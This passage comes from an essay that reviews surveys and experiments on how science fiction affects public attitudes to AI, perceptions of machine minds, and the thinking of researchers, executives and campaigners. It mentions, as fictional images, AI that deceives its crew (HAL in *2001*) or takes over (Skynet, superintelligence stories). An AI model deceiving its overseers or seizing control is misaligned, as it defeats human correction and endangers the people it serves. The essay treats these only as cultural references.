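Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons. These fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The difference between fans and others is only a correlation, but the effect of question order is better evidence that fiction influences opinion, because the researchers decided who answered the film questions first.

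Still, the result for I, Robot enthusiasts comes from a small part of the sample. If devoted fans were a tenth of the respondents, there would be about 50 in each group and the margin of error would be about 20 points. Only a very large effect, or a moderate one exaggerated by chance, could show up in so few people. An effect confined to these fans would also barely change the overall result, since a 20-point shift in a tenth of the population moves the average by two points. The effect may be real, but it doesn't deserve much confidence until another team finds it in a larger group of enthusiasts.

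The phrase "killer robot" seems to make even less difference. Young and Carpenter found no more opposition when they used it than when they called the weapons autonomous. In Carpenter's earlier polling, people supported a proposed ban equally whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against fully autonomous weapons.

Opinions about these weapons can still change. In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Michael Horowitz wrote that public support rose when he described the weapons as more necessary. Such a description gives people a new reason to accept the weapons. A frightening name may have so little effect because people already find the weapons frightening.

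Pictures from films may matter more when they accompany an argument. Brewer and his colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people saw either menacing images, including Skynet and Ultron (a murderous robot from the *Avengers* films), or images of gentle helper robots. They also read a text that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing images and read the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who saw the gentle robots and read the text about progress.

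Text alone does not always change what people think about AI. In an experiment for a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that people felt more positive about AI when they read about both progress and Pandora's box, but the frames had no other discernible effect on their views. Participants still often mentioned threatening computers and killer robots in their own comments. Obozintsev takes this to mean that entertainment gives people a foundation for understanding AI. Participants knew these images, but it is less clear that they used them to decide what they thought about AI.

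### Experiments with stories

Telling people a story affects them more than reminding them of a film. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read a short story about harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Concern about AI rose after every story, but more after the versions with a victim, which readers found more vivid.

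Since every participant read something, the general rise could come partly from answering the same question twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The comparison between the two versions avoids this problem, so including a victim probably did make a difference. But most of the stories were based on news reports. Only one was set in a hypothetical future, in which an AI system had designed a nerve agent. Its version with a victim was the most compelling of all, but nerve agents are frightening enough that we can't attribute this to the storytelling alone.

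*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read an invented story, people who also discussed it interactively, and people who read no story. All three groups named possible harms from AI in healthcare, which the researchers sorted into 17 kinds. About 79% of the answers from people who read no story fell into three kinds: worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy.

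To measure how widely the answers were spread, the researchers used Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers of each kind. *H* was 2.33 with no story, 2.93 with a story and 3.70 with a story and a discussion. These numbers are easier to read as 2 to the power *H*, the number of equally common kinds that would give the same spread. That comes to about 5, then 7.6, then 13. Political harms and violence carried out with the help of technology came up only among those who had discussed the story.

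This is quite good evidence that a story can help people think of risks they would otherwise miss, and better evidence that discussing a story can. But people can think of a risk without believing it will happen. A patient might list thirteen kinds of harm and still be happy for the hospital to use the software.

The largest experiments used news headlines rather than fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about problems such as biased systems. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described harm it was already doing, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about present harms,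 and people remained much more worried about the present harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, points out that this leaves open a question about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a regulator can fund two investigations from one budget. The more relevant finding for fiction is that a few alarming words can raise concern about AI catastrophe. However, Hoes and Gilardi's participants read those words as news, while people watching the same catastrophe in a cinema know it is made up.

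Few of these experiments seriously tested fiction. Young and Carpenter mentioned films, the 2021 experiment showed pictures of film villains, and people followed invented events only in the healthcare stories and the one about a nerve agent. None of the experiments showed people a whole film and asked them about AI again a month later.

### Concern since ChatGPT

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed roughly 5,000 adults, and half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% said they were more excited than concerned.

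Getting used to AI doesn't seem to have reassured people much. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a 2025 paper, compares Americans' opinions of AI science with their opinions of climate science and science in general. They viewed AI science more negatively, and their biggest worry was unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people started using AI.

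Most people still don't expect a machine takeover. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports a survey of Americans conducted after the release of ChatGPT. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. Most respondents disagreed with statements predicting such an outcome and were fairly optimistic about AI. People who were more comfortable with technology viewed AI more favourably, as did people who were less lonely. These findings are easy to reconcile with the rise in concern if most of that concern is about jobs, false information or cheating at school rather than a takeover.

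The timing also suggests that fiction isn't the main cause of the increase. *2001* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, so the 37% in 2021 already reflected any effect they had produced by then. Between 2021 and 2025, AI products, news about AI and public warnings from the people who build it changed far more than the available films did. Fiction could still have contributed. A person who hears a scientist warn about losing control of AI may find the warning easier to picture, and so more alarming, because of a film they saw at fourteen. The warning and the film would then both be causes, but a survey that asked only about recent viewing would miss the film's effect.

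### Do friendly robots make Japan less afraid?

People often say that the Japanese like robots because their stories are about friendly ones. The usual example is Astro Boy, a robot child with a strong sense of justice who first appeared in Osamu Tezuka's comics in the early 1950s. Westerners, on this account, expect the worst because they grew up with Frankenstein's creature and the Terminator. If this were true, it would be evidence of the long-term influence that short experiments can't detect.

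Some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI differ between countries. Only 11% of the British respondents in *Scary Robots* were excited by the idea of AI as a perfect friend, and 30% were concerned. Cave and colleagues, citing the Royal Society report on AI narratives, say that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about this idea. In another Pew survey, from 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in general, compared with 50% of Americans.

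The difference is less clear when researchers ask about robots in general. In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes towards robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest from universities, so they weren't typical of their countries. Even so, the result counts against the idea that Astro Boy made the Japanese in general fond of robots and Hollywood made Americans afraid of them.

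American and Japanese stories also differ less than the claim requires. Nader and colleagues asked Americans which images came to mind when they thought of AI, and 647 chose helpful robots while 527 chose killer robots. American fiction includes R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as Skynet. Japanese fiction has menacing machines too, and Japanese audiences also saw *Terminator 2*.

Even if two countries clearly differ in both their stories and their attitudes, that doesn't show that one caused the other. Japan has had industrial robots in its factories for decades and has an ageing population that needs carers. Some writers also credit Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. With only two countries to compare, any of these would explain the attitudes as well as Astro Boy does. The attitudes could even have led to the stories, because a public that likes robots will buy comics about nice ones. The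 same problem affects the comparison of Chinese and American newspaper coverage of AlphaGo.

A better test would compare people within the same country. If friendly stories make people trust robots, Japanese people who grew up reading a lot of them should trust robots more than Japanese people of the same age and background who didn't. Westerners who read Japanese comics as children should also trust robots more than their neighbours who didn't.

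A more recent experiment suggests that people in different countries may reason about AI in similar ways, at least when they have specific information. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied what they told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and people responded similarly in all four countries (Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, 2026). The experiment didn't measure exposure to fiction or include Japan. But if national stories strongly affected how people interpret information about armed robots, the responses would probably have differed more.

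### Do scientists use science fiction as an excuse?

Jenny Kitzinger, a British media researcher, argued in a 2010 article that science fiction gives scientists and officials an alibi. When people object to a new technology, its supporters can say that these critics have seen too many films and are confusing fiction with reality, instead of answering the objection.

People do blame films for what the public believes about AI. *Scary Robots* begins with a House of Lords report which said that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In interviews for *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of ten British researchers and four of eight Canadian ones mentioned exaggerated public portrayals of AI. One complained of a culture of reporting AI as though it came "from the films". But these researchers were mostly objecting to hype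 about what AI could do, which is different from calling the public's fears childish. They may also have been right about the coverage. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* describes how the *Wall Street Journal* reported a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", with a still from *RoboCop*.

The autonomous weapons debate is the best test of Kitzinger's argument, because supporters of the weapons have accused campaigners of using films to scare people. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, doubted this. She pointed out that fiction about armed robots varies a great deal, so someone would have to explain why the uprising stories in particular had become so prominent in politics. She thought it was because people already worried about letting machines decide whom to kill. The evidence she later collected with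 Young supports her. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition, and when people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and practical reasons and very few mentioned science fiction. The British focus groups that Pintér describes suggest much the same.

A decent reply is that people often don't know where their beliefs came from. A man who watched *The Terminator* at twelve may say at forty that he objects to autonomous weapons because a machine can't be held responsible for a death. He would be sincere, but the film might still be why he finds the argument so convincing. The open answers can't show what made people's stated reasons attractive to them. Films can also distort a reasonable worry without creating it. Cave and colleagues suggest that imagining AI as a robot may lead people to worry about machines with guns and overlook biased algorithms.

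But even if the film did start the man worrying, his argument about responsibility is as good or as bad as it would be if he had read it in a law journal, and a defence ministry would still have to answer it. The origin of a belief matters only when the person has nothing else to support it. Someone who thinks computers will inevitably hate us and can cite only AM or Skynet has no evidence, and it would be fair to tell him so.

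Dismissing people's worries as science fiction may also confirm their suspicion that their views don't count. In *Scary Robots*, 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When Cave and colleagues asked why, about 30% said that nobody wanted their opinion, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

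## Does fiction make people more likely to see minds in machines?

Fiction probably can make people more likely to see minds in machines, but researchers have hardly tested this. The main experiment with a robot film didn't ask viewers whether robots have minds. Short informational videos do change how much thinking and feeling people attribute to language models, so a film plausibly could too.

Psychologists call the judgement that something has a mind "mind attribution", and often divide it into agency (the ability to think, plan and remember) and experience (the ability to feel). A person can attribute one to a machine without the other. In *2001*, HAL shows agency when he beats Poole at chess, and experience when he says he is afraid, if he is sincere.

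### How many people think AI is conscious?

How people answer surveys about minds in machines depends heavily on the question. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". They said this included perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious, according to a University of Waterloo press release. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a review by a Google DeepMind researcher, cites a survey by Anthis and colleagues on whether sentient AI already exists. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) asked American voters about legal rights instead.

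| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | The probability that an AI system has subjective experience now | Median of 5% for the public, 1% for AI researchers |
| Anthis and colleagues, cited by Comșa | Whether sentient AI is already here | About 20% said yes |
| Colombatto and Fleming, in the University of Waterloo release | Whether ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness | About two-thirds said yes |
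| The Center Square, June 2026 | Whether AI should always be a tool or could eventually have legal rights | 77% chose tool, 11% chose rights |

One person could give all the majority answers. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything. She will say no if a pollster asks whether sentient AI exists, but she may say yes if asked whether it could be conscious to some degree. She may also want machines to remain tools whatever they feel.

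Colombatto overstates the result in the Waterloo press release by saying that AI consciousness is already a reality for most of the public. Comșa describes the same result as a willingness to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness, which is much weaker than being convinced.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's mean answer was 16% and the researchers' was 12%, far above the medians, so a minority in both groups must have given high probabilities. Both groups expected the chance to grow. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' to 25% and 70%. These answers date from May 2024, and people who have since used newer models may think differently.

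Polls about AI rights are a poor substitute for polls about AI consciousness. Comșa reports that about 27% of American adults supported legal rights for AI in 2023, compared with 11% in The Center Square poll three years later. This doesn't show that support fell, because voters in the later poll could instead choose to describe AI as a tool "controlled by humans". The pollster, Mike Noble, said that many people had watched a lot of science fiction films, but gave no figures linking the films to people's answers.

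### What a robot film changed

*Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) reports an experiment that tested whether a film affects what people think of robots. The researchers recruited 65 students and analysed the answers of 56, excluding those who missed the second survey or already knew one of the films. Of the 56, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview an inventor of a time machine. The two groups were about equally absorbed, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 on a transportation scale from 1 to 7, so any difference between them is unlikely to be because one film was more gripping.

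The researchers thought people find humanlike robots unsettling partly because they have no idea how such a machine would fit into their world. They expected the film to give viewers a clearer concept of the robot by showing what it does and why. Viewers could then connect the robot more easily with their own lives and values, which would make them more willing to use one. The researchers describe this as fiction supplying "meaning", which they define as expected relationships among things in the world and between those things and oneself.

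The students answered questions on scales from 1 to 5 straight after the film and again about 16 days later. The table compares those who saw *Robot and Frank* with those who saw the other film.

| | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of their concept of care robots | +1.00 (standard error 0.23) | +0.97 (0.23) |
| Willingness to use or buy one | +0.16 (0.25) | +0.12 (0.26) |
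| Part of the change in willingness credited to the proposed steps | +0.30 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.70) | +0.32 (0.08 to 0.76) |

The film's effect on clarity was large, roughly 1.2 standard deviations, and it hardly shrank in two weeks, so it was more than priming. But the film was almost certain to have this effect. One question was whether the students could name chores that a robot might do for an elderly person, and half of them had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot looks after one. A documentary might have worked as well. The other film had no robots, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a story from the effect of information.

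The students who saw the robot film were not detectably more willing to use a robot. Because there were so few participants, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.34 to +0.66, so the film could have made people slightly less willing or considerably more willing.

The third row of the table looks more impressive than it is. The figure of 0.30 comes from multiplying the three steps together:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

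The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 points more connection to oneself, and each point of connection with 0.79 points more willingness. The researchers randomized only who saw the film. The other two numbers are correlations between answers the same students gave in one sitting, and a student who already liked robots would probably score high on both. The questions also overlap, since the researchers measured connection by asking whether using robots to support elderly people fitted the students' principles, and willingness by asking whether the students could imagine using one in old age.

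The steps added 0.30, but the total was only 0.16, so something else lowered it. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better may also make some people like the idea less.

None of these questions was about whether a robot can think or feel, and *Robot and Frank* could push viewers toward either answer. Frank comes to treat the robot as a friend, but the robot tells him that it knows it isn't alive, much as he knows he is alive because he thinks. Viewers who share Frank's affection may come away with a different belief from those who believe what the robot says.

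An earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel came closer to the question. It concerned the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become more likeable as they become more humanlike, then suddenly eerie when they are almost human. Two groups read about the same robot, one in a short story and the other in a leaflet. The story readers found the robot less eerie, apparently because the story made it seem more human. Seeming human isn't quite the same as having a mind, but someone who sees a robot as more human may well be readier to believe that it feels something.

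Viewers may also keep what they learn from fiction separate from what they believe about the world. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by David Rapp and others in which people answering questions about reality used information from a fantastic story less often than information from a story set in an ordinary world. If so, a care robot in a house like the viewer's own may change beliefs more than an android on a starship.

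### Videos, descriptions and choice of words

Experiments on nonfiction portrayals of AI have larger samples, and some included direct questions about minds. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 Americans, who watched either a video of under five minutes or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data, but one part differed, presenting the models as machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

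People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 versus 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities, such as getting tired, stayed close to 1. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. Nine months later, the researchers found the same pattern among 604 new participants.

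About half a point is a fair amount for a five-minute video, and a film gives its audience much longer with a machine that jokes, grieves or begs for its life. But the participants had no reason to think the video was made up, whereas people watching *Ex Machina* know an actress is playing Ava. The researchers also measured beliefs in the same session, so the change might not have lasted. Even participants who saw the companion video thought language models could reason but hardly feel, and rated their emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

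Believing that a machine has feelings doesn't seem to make people trust it more. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who saw the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated a language model's mental states and then decided whether to revise their choices on its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it more capable of experience took less. So even if films persuade people that machines feel, that won't necessarily make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

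Fictional machines that think and feel usually also act on their own initiative, so it is hard to tell which trait an audience is reacting to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separated sentience from autonomy in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, then abandons its calculations to read about wind. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The text is close to a short story, and the researchers call their method "science fiction science".

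In the first two experiments, the sentient description raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points out of 100 and the autonomous description by about 28. Much of this is just reading comprehension, since people who had read that Corion has emotions said it has emotions. Participants also inferred traits they had not read about, which is more informative. Those who knew only that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient than those who knew it wasn't autonomous. Those who knew only that it was sentient also assumed it could direct itself.

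Reading about Corion also slightly changed what participants thought about other machines. After reading about an autonomous Corion, they agreed more that robots and AIs in general deserve respectful treatment and that they may harm people. The effect on perceived harm was small, and barely detectable in the largest experiment. Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the description left out autonomy and participants could assume it. When the researchers specified autonomy separately, describing Corion as sentient did not make AI seem more harmful. Neither description reliably increased support for banning advanced AI.

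If films work the same way, a machine that feels will frighten an audience mainly when it also seems able to act by itself. Lem's personoids feel a great deal, but they can do nothing to Dobb, so nobody has reason to fear them. HAL would be much less alarming if he felt fear but couldn't control the doors. However, participants read about Corion as a set of facts, so the experiments can't show that a film would have the same effect.

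Changing only the wording seems to have very little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, collected 815 usable responses between January and May 2026. Most participants read one of two versions of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, they answered questions such as who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

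The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing. That comparison had no control group, but it suggests that a single reading session can change some opinions.

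Readers of the catastrophe articles also used more humanlike terms when they described a conversation with a chatbot afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.671, and elsewhere the paper calls a similar value, 2.893, weak.

The study is compatible with the one by Chen and colleagues. Hou and colleagues never asked whether AI has a mind, so their survey could have missed a change in readers' views on that. The companion video also gave people information about what language models are, whereas the two versions of each article differed only in wording. A film about a conscious robot is more like the video, because the robot's inner life is part of the plot. These results count against the worry that verbs such as "think" mislead readers, but they provide little evidence about how fiction such as *Westworld* affects viewers.

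### Films or chatbots?

Fiction may matter less now that so many people talk to machines themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. People watching a film imagine a machine with a mind for two hours, but they can ask a chatbot their own questions and get fluent answers as often as they like.

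People also see minds in things without help from stories about AI. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or hid from one another. In the 1960s some users of ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions, felt that it understood them. A fluent chatbot should trigger the same habit much more strongly. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that a language model he had talked to was sentient.

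In the University of Waterloo survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Conversation may have convinced them, or people who already sensed a mind in it may have used it more because they enjoyed talking to it. Use could also lead to belief if people think some tasks require feeling. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, whereas most researchers didn't think so about any task in the survey. Someone who holds the public's view and then gets good counselling from a chatbot has a reason to think it feels, whether or not they have seen *Her*.

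More contact with language models doesn't always lead people to see more of a mind in them. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating of the models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 on the ten items that Chen and colleagues used in both studies, while emotional ratings barely changed. The two samples differed, because the researchers screened the first by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used language models. In the second study, some participants answered factual questions with the help of a chatbot's replies before they rated its mind. Among those who had watched the companion or tool video, this lowered cognitive ratings by about half a point.

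The researchers had written the chatbot's replies in advance and made half of them contradict themselves, so participants may have been sceptical because they noticed the errors. Nobody held a conversation with the chatbot or confided in it, so the study doesn't show that using chatbots makes people sceptical. What people talk to a chatbot about may matter more than how often they use it. Comșa cites a small Korean study by Kang and colleagues in which people read samples of chatbot conversations. Readers thought the chatbot was more likely to be conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and less likely when it displayed a lot of knowledge. So someone who looks up dates and someone who discusses a divorce could come to opposite conclusions about the same model.

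Developers can influence this too, because they train chatbots how to answer questions about themselves. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash such a question in March 2026, it replied that it was not conscious and had no feelings. Films tend to give machines feelings, as when HAL says he is afraid, because a machine that feels nothing is usually a less interesting character.

The effect of fiction could also depend on whether people use chatbots. *Her* might have little effect on someone who never uses one, but lead someone who does to treat an affectionate reply as a sign of love. In that case, it would make little sense to ask whether fiction or chatbot use matters more, because the effect would require both.

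An experiment could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use chatbots and randomly assign each person to watch either a film about a machine with feelings or a film with no machines. Separately, they would randomly assign each person to spend a month either discussing their life with a chatbot or keeping a diary. Participants would rate the mental capacities of language models before the month, straight after it and a few months later. Comparing the groups' ratings would show whether films, conversations or both make a difference. If films mainly affect how people interpret conversations, the choice of film will make a bigger difference among those who talked to the chatbot.

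Such an experiment would need far more people than the 56 who took part in the study by Appel and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations for either toss, the total number of participants has to be about

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes roughly 800 people. Detecting a difference of the same size between the film's effect on chatbot users and its effect on diary keepers takes four times as many, about 3,200. The experiment would be easier to run now than later, because the number of people who rarely use chatbots is falling.

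## Has fiction influenced AI researchers, developers and governments?

Fiction has led some researchers into AI, and people who build or regulate AI often borrow images from fiction to explain what they already think. There are few documented cases of fiction changing a decision. In the most famous one, Ronald Reagan's viewing of the film *WarGames*, experts had already been worrying for sixteen years about the problem the film depicted.

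A film that worried one president could do more to change the law than a film that slightly worried a million viewers. But presidents have advisers and researchers know their field, so they have less need than most viewers for films to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Each kind of influence needs different evidence. People can usually say roughly what made them want a job, and anyone can see when a politician borrows an image from a film. It is much harder to tell whether a story changed a decision, because even the decision-maker may not know.

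### Careers and research problems

In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They concluded that literature plays a role in career choice, research focus, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies that research might lead to.

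*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes one interviewee who wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a sort of real Susan Calvin, largely because of Asimov's robot stories. This is believable, but plenty of teenagers who liked machines read Asimov and went into other fields, and this interviewee might have gone into robotics anyway. Twenty interviews are also too few to show how common such cases are. If one person in a random sample of twenty reported this, the true share among researchers could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. People who agree to talk about their reading probably also read more than their colleagues.

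The effects on research problems seem smaller. A researcher in network technology said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface but didn't give them their ideas. Another, who worked on affective computing (machines that respond to emotion), said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave. Dillon also mentions wider evidence that Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* influenced people working on virtual reality.

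Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design a pulley that would haul things into space. He got the idea from Arthur C. Clarke's fiction, and it didn't work. This is one of the clearest examples of fiction influencing an AI researcher, although the project had nothing to do with AI. Minsky probably wouldn't have spent those months on it without Clarke's fiction, even though a Soviet engineer, Yuri Artsutanov, had published the idea of a space elevator long before Clarke used it. Dillon says that such direct influence is very rare and that many of the stories about it are apocryphal. For example, Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction.

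### Scientists who advised film-makers

Researchers have also influenced fiction, which makes it harder to tell who got an idea from whom. Stanley Kubrick consulted Minsky and I. J. Good while making *2001*. Minsky later recalled seeing a colourful set for the inside of HAL and telling Kubrick that a real computer would just have a lot of little black boxes, after which Kubrick had the set redesigned. Clarke's novel names Minsky and Good as the scientists whose fictional breakthrough in the 1980s, a way to grow neural networks automatically, made HAL possible.

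Good published his argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, three years before *2001* came out. So researchers who love the film and share Good's worries about control may have got those worries from him, or they may admire the film because Kubrick had talked to people like Good. But Kubrick and Clarke wrote the plot, so the advisers may have influenced how plausible HAL seems more than what HAL does.

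### Images for views already held

Most of what researchers say about fiction concerns communication. Some of Dillon's interviewees used *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* when they talked to the public, either as an example or to explain why their own work is nothing like that. One major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she should read them. Dillon thinks shared reading helps unite such communities but may exclude people who don't know the same books, most of which seem to be by white British and American men.

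In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars online for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars came from fields including computing, literature and social science. They were asked which stories about AI were common, how far these differed from reality, who told them, and which were missing. They said that the hopeful stories were either far too optimistic or treated AI as a kind of magic. The frightening ones were about a superintelligence taking over or a machine threatening people's jobs or safety. Everyone found this polarisation unhelpful. The missing stories they suggested were about ordinary things such as gardening, cooking, music lessons, dating, bird migration and care for elderly people.

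Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They conclude that the dominant stories mislead the public, but surveys of the public only weakly support this. The experts were describing an effect on other people. It would be more surprising and useful to learn that researchers who dislike these stories had changed their own work because of them.

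Heads of AI companies often mention fiction, usually with approval. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the film *Her* prophetic about how people would interact with AI. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that talks fluently, he posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the film's operating system, then said Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and she had refused. OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky that many listeners thought sounded like hers. It said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before it approached Johansson.

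*Her* probably influenced the decision to make Johansson an offer, but that decision was about how ChatGPT should sound, and voice assistants such as Siri existed before the film. Altman also borrowed only part of the story, leaving out the ending, in which the operating systems lose interest in people and leave.

Elon Musk's company xAI said in November 2023 that it had modelled its chatbot Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction. The name comes from a Robert Heinlein novel, in which "grok" means to understand deeply. Fiction seems to have influenced this product too, in its jokes and its name. That same month Musk told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that Banks's Culture novels were by far the best picture of a future with AI. In those books, benevolent machines called Minds run a society in which nobody lacks anything.

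Musk has also used fiction as a warning. In interviews since 2024 he has said that the lesson of *2001* is not to make an AI lie, which is a fair reading of what goes wrong with HAL in Clarke's novel. But he had already announced in April 2023 that he wanted to build an AI that sought the truth, while complaining about how OpenAI trained its models. There is no sign that he got this view from *2001*, though he uses HAL to illustrate it.

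Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) from a poem by Richard Brautigan. In the essay, Amodei uses Banks's *The Player of Games* to suggest that a society based on cooperation can beat one based on domination. Yet he also says he wants to avoid science fiction's "baggage", because people take a prediction less seriously when it sounds like a novel. "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), his essay about the dangers of AI, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask aliens is how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei probably did not need the film to start worrying about AI, since he had co-written a well-known paper in 2016 on how AI systems could cause accidents.

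None of the three says he would have built something different without reading or seeing these works. They also have a reason to mention the works, since a popular film makes an unfamiliar product easy to describe. Developers use fiction much more directly when they choose stories to train their models on.

### The campaign against killer robots

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and took part in their main events to see whether they used *The Terminator* to frighten people. Scholars of international relations often claim that popular culture affects policy, but she noted that they rarely test this with observations.

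Her earlier article for Good Authority describes a May 2014 United Nations meeting in Geneva, where delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons. She reports that no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. The speakers who did refer to science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign as hype. Nils Melzer, a security expert, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and said he would be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

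Still, the coalition did call itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Journalists had been illustrating reports on such weapons with film robots since at least 2007, and one veteran campaigner, Marc Garlasco, said it was best to get science fiction out of the way first and then talk about the real world. The campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but with governments and military lawyers they talked about "meaningful human control" and the laws of war.

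Campaigners who want governments to take them seriously have a reason to tell an interviewer that they avoid referring to Hollywood films. Carpenter's own observations in Geneva are therefore more valuable than the interviews, because she could hear who brought up films.

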